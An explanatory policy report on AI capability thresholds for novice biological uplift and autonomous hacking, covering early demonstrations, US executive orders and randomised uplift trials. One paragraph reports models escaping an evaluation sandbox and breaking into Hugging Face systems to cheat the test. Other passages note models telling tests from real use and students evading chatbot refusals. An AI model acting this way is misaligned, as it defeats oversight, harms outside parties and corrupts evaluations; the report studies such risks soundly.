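# Dangerous AI capabilities as triggers for government action: novice uplift in biology and autonomous hacking

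## Capability thresholds and the ways a government can respond

As AI models have become more capable, their developers and several governments have tried to specify in advance which abilities would be dangerous enough to require a response. They usually do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger a decision or a safeguard once a model reaches them. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls such abilities "tripwire capabilities".

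Policy writers have long expected two AI capabilities to make governments act. One is novice uplift in biology, the extra help that a model gives to untrained people attempting work that could lead to a biological weapon. The other is autonomous cyber-offence, in which an AI system finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems with little or no human direction. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers, companies and testing bodies produced evidence of both. The quality of this evidence varied widely, and governments did not react to all of it in the same way. Some terms need defining before we can work out which evidence led governments to act, and why.

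### Compute, risk and capability thresholds

A threshold can be based on training compute, risk or capability, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. A risk threshold combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In civil aviation, for example, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do or help someone do. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed to one for biology, based on whether a model would "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats (quoted in Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026).

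Compute is easy to measure and easy for outsiders to check, but developers can game it, and a compute threshold can quickly become outdated. Risk is much closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. One attempt, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts from the historical frequency of a given kind of harm without language models, adjusts it using incident reports and expert opinion, and estimates how much the models add. A decision based on such an estimate would rely heavily on judgement. Most developers base their thresholds on capability instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whereas most mature safety-critical industries use severity and likelihood.

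Experts agree less on what should happen once a model crosses a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a model is too dangerous. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else a company should do. The survey defined a capability threshold as a level of ability together with adequate safeguards, and kept the term "red line" for abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. It acknowledges that not everyone uses the words this way. The plainer usage, in which the threshold is the ability and the safeguards are a response to it, separates two questions that officials have to answer: whether a model has the ability, and what safeguards it needs.

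### Novice uplift and the counterfactual baseline

Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group of people who have the model with a group who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared two such groups over eight weeks of laboratory work, in four-hour sessions five days a week, with laptops and phones that the study supplied. One group had the internet, large language models (LLMs, the text-producing systems behind chatbots) and some training in how to use them. The other had only the internet, with firewalls blocking every known LLM tool, including the AI summaries on search pages. Its members could read forums but not post on them, because replies could have given them the kind of help an LLM provides. If the groups are otherwise alike, a difference in their results comes from the combination of the model and the training.

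Researchers have to assign access to the model at random. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might pick the AI and do better for that reason alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers this problem and several others. Organisations also define "uplift" differently. According to the same guidelines, the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models, uses the word for harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, which involves no human group.

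Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone)

A U of 1 means no help, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. Where people alone would score zero, U goes to infinity, and the researchers treat that as a separate warning sign because the model has made an incapable person capable. They also want a third test condition, with the AI working alone, to show whether the person contributed anything beyond passing on the model's answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so U is roughly 3.5. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is always larger than the plain ratio when accuracy improves.

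Even accurate ratios can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that raises novices' success rate from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 has the same U as one that raises it from 10 in 100 to 50 in 100, but the second produces ten times as many additional successes.

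The measured uplift then depends on the counterfactual baseline, which is what the group without the model could do anyway with the internet or other available models. A "pre-AI" baseline allows roughly the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline adds the most helpful models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant. Suppose that three successive models each raise novices' success rate by three percentage points over the previous model. Each looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but the third is nine points above the 2023 baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

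Some companies have begun to use a post-AI baseline, judging their models against those of their rivals, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Koessler and colleagues had already pointed out that this can lead each company to behave recklessly, in part because it expects the others to. But the post-AI baseline has some justification. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that holding back a freely downloadable model adds little safety if the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The pre-AI baseline is also getting harder to build. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours.

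Governments have also compared models against baselines. In the *Public Safety* chapter of its 2024 report on openly released models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that no model at the time offered uplift on chemical, biological or nuclear tasks beyond what open sources on the internet provided. It added that future models might.

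### Autonomous cyber-offence

For hacking, it is useful to ask how much of an attack the model carries out alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "cyberattack chain" in which attackers survey possible targets and look for vulnerabilities (flaws in the software). They then develop and deploy a way to exploit a flaw, keep their access to the system, and steal data or destroy something. Before that last step, attackers inside a network usually also gain administrator rights (privilege escalation) and move from one machine to the next (lateral movement).

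A model that writes one piece of attack code on request helps with one step of an attack, and a skilled person still has to connect that step to the rest. A model starts to act autonomously when it moves on to the next step by itself, reading error messages and trying another route when one fails. Evaluators therefore test models on whole attack sequences as well as single puzzles, often on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. They tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, in this way.

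### Why defence and intelligence agencies care about both

Security agencies plan around a fairly short list of actors who could do great damage. For biological weapons and attacks on critical systems, these have mainly been states and people with years of training. A widely available model that could help novices make biological weapons, or could hack autonomously, would lengthen the list, and small groups are harder to watch and deter than states. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the aim of keeping weapons capabilities "out of novices' hands."

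*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a workable test. A capability becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more actors cause a harm, or when it makes causing that harm substantially faster, larger in scale, more reliable or easier to conceal. Musheno treats money, materials, expertise and access as rungs on a ladder, and asks which of an actor's missing rungs the model supplies.

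A cyber operation happens entirely on computers, so a model can in principle carry out every step. Producing a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and hands-on work, which good written advice does not replace. An official who hears that one model "helps with bioweapons" and another "hacks autonomously" is therefore hearing about capabilities that differ in how much else is needed to cause harm.

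A government has reasons to want AI hacking ability as well as to fear it, since defenders who find a flaw first can repair it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes the US cyber order of June 2026 as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector.

### Demonstrations, measurements and incidents

Evidence that a model is dangerous can come from a demonstration, a measurement or an incident, and these support different conclusions.

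A demonstration shows, in a single instance, that something can be done. It needs no control group and a minister can grasp it in minutes, but it doesn't establish whether the model made the difference. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI called an early biology exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a "cautionary tale" because it lacked any comparison with existing technology such as web search. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. They say the exercise tends to stop once the output appears, before anyone asks whether a person could use it.

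Measurements record how often a model succeeds or how much it helps. UK AISI found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that the length of the cyber tasks they could finish unassisted was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, according to CSIS, the institute put the doubling time at only a few months. These figures can be checked and tracked, but they come from proxy tasks. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a safer task and argue that it resembles the dangerous one. Frontier models also increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a low score is less reassuring than it used to be.

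An incident is a breach or a harm in the world outside the test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed one that began in an internal cyber evaluation. Models had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. No baseline is needed to establish that the break-in happened, but a single event is weak evidence of how often such incidents will occur and no evidence about novices.

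### Five kinds of response

"The government acted" can mean almost anything from a speech to a ban. Five kinds of response cover most of the range.

1. Warning and convening. Officials speak about a danger in public, call in companies or gather other governments. At the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised an urgent need to understand and manage the risks together. It bound nobody to a particular measure.
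2. Testing and information. The state examines models itself, as UK AISI does, or obtains results and early access from developers.
3. Preparing defences. The government leaves the model alone and strengthens whatever it could be used against, for example by repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or speeding up vaccine development.
4. Restricting a model. An authority limits who may use or receive a particular model, or holds up its release. An export control on a named model belongs here.
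5. Passing a law. A legislature creates duties that apply to later models too and that survive a change of government better than an executive decision does.

A government can adopt these responses in any order, and one document can contain several. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), combines testing with defence. It makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for a classified threshold of cyber capability, and it orders a clearinghouse to coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws. One clause bars reading the testing scheme as authority for mandatory licensing of new models. Because the order is not a statute, a later president can revoke it, as happened to the US order on AI of 2023.

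### The prediction

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the coming years will bring "the first genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI". Aschenbrenner suggested these might involve "helping novices make bioweapons", "autonomously hacking critical systems", or something else entirely. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, or work with the state as defence contractors do.

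Aschenbrenner expected demonstrations to be only one cause of government action. He also counted on enormous AI revenues, a growing consensus among scientists and executives, and the discovery of Chinese spying inside American AI companies, which he thought fairly likely to be a major factor in the final trigger. He expected the government to be slow to act, as it was with the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials dismissed the danger for weeks and then shut the country down, and with the atomic bomb, when Einstein's 1939 letter led at first to a committee and $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research. This makes the forecast hard to refute, since a government that has done nothing may still act later.

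The sharpest dispute is over the last step. The forum essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that Aschenbrenner's premises about computing power, automation and military competition are believable, but denies that a state takeover follows from them. The earlier steps can be tested without settling that dispute, because none of the five responses above amounts to a takeover. The cases can show whether evidence of these two abilities alarmed officials, and whether the alarm led to action. Timing alone is weak proof that it did, because governments act on AI for many reasons, including trade and rivalry with China. Timing counts for more when officials cite the evidence themselves, or when the measure fits the danger, as when a biology result is followed by DNA screening rather than by a general speech about innovation.

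## Early biology and chemistry demonstrations and the US order of 2023

US officials saw several demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities in 2022 and 2023. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered both novice uplift in biology and automated hacking. Part of the order was probably a response to the demonstrations. But they were weak evidence, because nobody made a weapon in any of them and none had a control group of people working without AI.

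### A drug-discovery model with its scoring reversed

The earliest demonstration came from chemistry and didn't involve a chatbot. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to talk about how people could misuse AI tools like its own. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They wrote that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them before.

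The company had a program that proposes new molecules, guided by other models that predict each molecule's effects in the body. Normally the program rewards predicted activity against a disease target and penalises predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity as well. According to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by Ekins that reproduces the article's first page, the program took less than six hours on an in-house server to generate 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' target score. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and many of the new ones were predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

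The results were all predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer-drug research, points out that nobody synthesised or tested the new molecules. The review sees the danger in how easily the researchers redirected a medical tool, which doesn't depend on whether any particular molecule would be as toxic as predicted. The exercise also didn't show what novices could do, because the people who ran it had built the program and worked with such models professionally.

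Officials still wanted to hear about the result. Ekins lists contact with the White House's science office and the National Security Council in March 2022. A talk to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons materials) and an invitation from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency followed later that year. The FBI also called. These contacts are weak evidence that anyone changed a policy because of the result. Ekins has since asked whether the work should have been done at all.

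### An hour in a classroom

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) extended the question to chatbots and people without scientific training. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* describes a course exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four. The groups spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, to guide them through planning a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and outlined how people obtain viruses, materials and outside help. One group met no refusals, and the other two got past occasional refusals with known techniques.

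The researchers concluded from this that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. They were more cautious in the body of the paper, where they accepted that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. One of the four pathogens would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but the researchers judged it out of reach for non-scientists, and the chatbots missed a requirement that makes it even harder to obtain. The more accessible pathogens were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released deliberately.

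Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They kept no detailed records of the prompts and worked from what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and they could use search engines on their own devices throughout. No group worked without a chatbot, which the Stanford researchers complained about. The exercise involved no laboratory work, so it didn't test whether the students could have acted on what they learned.

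Before the US order, Soice and colleagues recommended that outside experts evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 prior to public release. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, which they thought would mean less than 1% of the biomedical literature, and DNA-synthesis companies, which make custom genetic material, to screen every customer order.

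### Test tubes at the White House

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube onto the White House grounds for a briefing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) places the briefing in 2023 at the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing.

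This was far more vivid to officials than a table of test scores. But the ingredients were still separate, so the box held no weapon, and assembling them correctly is the hard part. Casagrande was also an expert, and the briefing could not show how far a novice would have got with the same chatbot, or how far Casagrande would have got without it.

His written account of the evidence is more careful than the prop. In December, Casagrande (2023) told Senator Schumer's AI forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that his company had been testing models since February, at first for Anthropic. Staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon and asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every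 question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

Gryphon also put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to models that simulated the performance of systems from several months or a year earlier. These did significantly worse than the newer models. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year before Gryphon's would probably have found a low risk, and that a year after Gryphon's, models might exist that could truly help an attacker.

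In a small study with RAND, teams planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were so few teams, and wrote that no sufficiently large comparison existed; larger controlled trials came later.

### Amodei's testimony

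*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), submitted to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, describes a six-month study that Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in causing biological harm, he wrote, require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The study examined whether AI could supply this knowledge and found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps "incompletely and unreliably".

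That finding is modest, and the alarm came from Amodei's forecast. He thought a "straightforward extrapolation" over two to three years implied a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. Gryphon's comparison of old and new versions gives the extrapolation some support, since the models were improving quickly. But both the finding and the trend concern written knowledge. Even if a model answered every question correctly, that would not show that an untrained person could use the answers to carry out the work in a laboratory.

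Amodei kept the details out of the public record and offered senators private briefings. He said Anthropic had already briefed a number of US officials, all of whom found the results "disquieting". Senators of both parties expressed alarm about an AI-assisted biological attack, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023).

Casagrande's and Amodei's accounts very likely overlap. Gryphon began testing Anthropic's models in February 2023, and in July Amodei described six months of work with outside experts. An official who heard both accounts may have counted the same evidence twice.

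### What the order contained

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its central term, in the text of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is the "dual-use foundation model". This means a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A model that someone could easily modify to perform at that level also counts. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

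- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across a wide range of targets
- permitting the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses. In the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, Paul Scharre explained that companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but that others can easily undo this with further training. Modifying a finished model might cost only a few hundred dollars.

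The definition is a capability threshold that covers both of the abilities policy writers expected to prompt government action. It was hard to use as a test because it didn't specify what counted as "substantially" or give a baseline for judging whether a barrier had fallen. The order therefore used training compute to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

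The order also set a limit for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations and less than 17 minutes to reach 10²³. The lower threshold makes sense if specialised biology models can be dangerous at far smaller sizes than chatbots. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that people could exploit biological design tools to design new pathogens or evade screening. Urbina and Ekins's program would not have met the lower threshold at any size, because its training data consisted of drug-like molecules, not biological sequences.

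The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Commerce had 90 days to start requiring companies to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the finished models and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, companies had to include any results they had on whether a model could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons or could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

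The reporting duty did not make release depend on passing a test. Amodei had asked Congress to consider such a requirement, and had accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. Soice and colleagues had wanted outside evaluation before public release. The order's milder approach relied on testing and on companies reporting their findings to the government.

The order went further in biology. It commissioned two efforts to understand AI's effect on biological risk, as CSET explains, and made federal research funding conditional on DNA-synthesis screening. In 2024 the White House published a framework for this screening, which included checking customers and the sequences they ordered, and reporting suspicious orders. The screening condition protected against misuse regardless of which AI model, if any, an attacker used.

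### How much the demonstrations had to do with it

One reason to think the demonstrations influenced the order is that researchers had access to officials. The White House spoke to Ekins in March 2022, Casagrande briefed its officials in 2023, and Anthropic briefed others before July. The order's wording also reflects similar concerns. Soice and colleagues, Casagrande and Amodei all worried about people who lacked expertise, and the definition's first example is help for "non-experts". The order also told the Energy Department to build tools able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, which resembles Amodei's reasoning.

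Semafor reported that two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". This is good evidence that top officials had the danger in mind, but it doesn't show what prompted their concern. A letter from the U.S. Senate (2024) later described the order as echoing concern over catastrophic risk, but the letter's signatories did not draft the order.

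Other facts count against the view that the order was simply a response to the demonstrations. Its statement of purpose mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, and cites no experiment. None of these demonstrations involved the definition's other two examples, automated hacking and evasion of human control, although Amodei mentioned both as future concerns. The drafters included those dangers without such a demonstration, so they might have included biology without one too.

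Some of the policy also existed before the evidence. Soice and colleagues wrote that people had understood the importance of universal DNA screening since 2006. Their senior author, Kevin Esvelt, was affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on such screening. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House four days before Amodei's hearing, including commitments to test for such dangers.

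A rival explanation concerns staff. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, from records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help develop the administration's AI policies. According to the newspaper, both men had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some have called a conflict of interest. Matheny later ran RAND, and Amodei's testimony notes that Matheny had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023.

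On this account, people who already took the danger seriously were shaping policy before the MIT exercise. The demonstrations would then be less important, but they would still matter, because officials with a policy in mind have to persuade colleagues, and showing them a box of test tubes helps. The investor's ties also don't show that the biology results were wrong.

The record supports, at most, the claim that the demonstrations contributed to the order. They probably helped put non-experts and biological weapons first in the definition, and probably strengthened an older argument for DNA screening. There is no sign that they influenced the cyber clause, the human-control clause or the compute thresholds.

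### The memorandum of 2024 and the revocation

A year later the administration set out to produce its own evidence. A national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the US AI Safety Institute 210 days to plan classified evaluations. The institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The evaluations would measure how far advanced models could generate or worsen deliberate biological threats, according to the summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The plan had to set the scope and priority of the tests and include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for offensive weapons development.

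Classified tests could answer questions that a briefing could not, because officials could use real threat information and see results that companies would never publish. However, outsiders would have no way to check the method. The 210-day period ended in May 2025, four months into the next administration.

By then President Trump had rescinded the order of 2023. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service records. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, this effectively ended the safety-testing requirements. The change did not follow any published finding that the biological danger was smaller than Biden's officials had thought. The new president had different priorities, and an executive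 order is easy for a president to revoke.

DNA screening was the part of the 2023 order that lasted, at least on paper. Executive Order 14292 renewed the link between screening and federal funding, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated it and called for enforcement, according to a later guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in Trump's cyber order of June 2026 also resemble those in Biden's order. A new national security memorandum on AI was issued the same month, but Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, describes its commitment as getting the most capable models to national security staff "without delay".

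The revised screening rules were due in August 2025. A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had delayed replacing key Biden-era directives and that the White House biosecurity team had shrunk. Three former officials told the newspaper that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

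## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

None of the 2022–2023 demonstrations compared novices who had AI with similar novices who didn't. RAND made such a comparison in 2024 with teams planning a biological attack on paper and found no significant difference, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). OpenAI ran a similar comparison, also in 2024, with biology experts and students using GPT-4, and found gains too small to rule out chance.

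Two further studies appeared in February 2026, with results that seem to conflict. In one, a laboratory study, novices with AI completed the key tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. In the other, which used computer-based biology problems, novices with AI were more than three times as accurate.

### How a novice-uplift trial works

For the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues advertised around Boston, at universities and on social media. They accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects. Because many already knew some science, they may have done better than ordinary members of the public would, with or without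 AI.

An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The random numbers came from a public source, so outsiders could check that nobody had tampered with the draw. All the participants had already taken the same four-hour course in using LLMs, so any real difference between the groups should come from access to the models.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so the models may have helped novices more than the public versions would have. Four people in the internet-only group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

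As a proxy, the researchers chose harmless exercises that use some of the same skills as making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants also did a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. The researchers deliberately used unrelated materials for the different tasks so that nobody practised a complete route to anything dangerous. Participants had an equipped laboratory but had to work out the methods without instructions. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do first.

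The trial's endpoint, the result that decides it, was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks within 39 sessions. The researchers registered it publicly before the work began, which stopped them from choosing whichever result looked best afterwards. They would call the AI group's lead statistically significant if a lead that large had less than a 5% chance of arising without any real effect. After the laboratory work ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the passing mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one.

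Graders shouldn't know which participants had AI, so two couriers collected the participants' samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together before the scientists measured them. The participants knew whether they had AI, and no trial of this kind can hide that from them.

### Four people against five

In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Those percentages stand for four people and five people. The success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, work out as follows:

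| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

The AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers expected. Their pilot work had suggested success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, or about 31 people against 14, and they recruited enough participants to detect a gap of that size.

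With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we hold the internet group's rate at 6.6%, that interval corresponds to between one and about 13 successes in the AI group. The data are therefore consistent with AI badly hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate.

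Another way to see this is to suppose that AI really doubles a novice's odds, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. In the internet group the odds were 5 to 71. Doubling them gives

10 / (10 + 71) ≈ 12.3%, or between nine and ten people out of 77.

Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI almost doubled the number of novices who succeeded, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect rather than finding "no significant difference". If AI tripled the odds of success, about 13 novices would succeed, and the trial would still miss the effect about a quarter of the time.

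The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to a range of possible effects. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, even though fewer people in the AI group had completed them. The estimate was above 1 because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, and the AI group did better on four of the five.

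The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but the researchers chose the method after seeing that successes were rare. The upper end of its range is more informative than the middle. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices modestly with such tasks, but are unlikely to have made them more than about 2.6 times as successful.

The most convincing sign of a benefit was in cell culture. The AI group's higher success rate narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the control group. But that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, so the groups may differ in ways other than access to AI, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

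The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The steps overlap, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. It still suggests that AI helped people get started and keep going.

### What forecasters had expected

The small effect surprised the specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), taken before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, which suggests that people who do this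 work every day underestimate how hard it is for a beginner.

The respondents had also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. Nobody can yet check these judgements about a rare event, but they indicate how much weight informed people would give to a trial.

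### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied 57 novices for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means on a computer, and the study involved no lab work. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English and philosophy. Over two months they answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one coding task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

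The tasks came from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for comparing AI models. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of them. The overall odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. From a starting accuracy of about 5%, that interval implies an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%. This improvement is large and unlikely to be due to chance. However, novices with AI still got about five out of six questions wrong because the questions were very hard.

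Expert virologists scored only 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The novices could get answers from AI, while the experts could not use it and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the novices' higher scores don't mean that they had acquired an expert's understanding.

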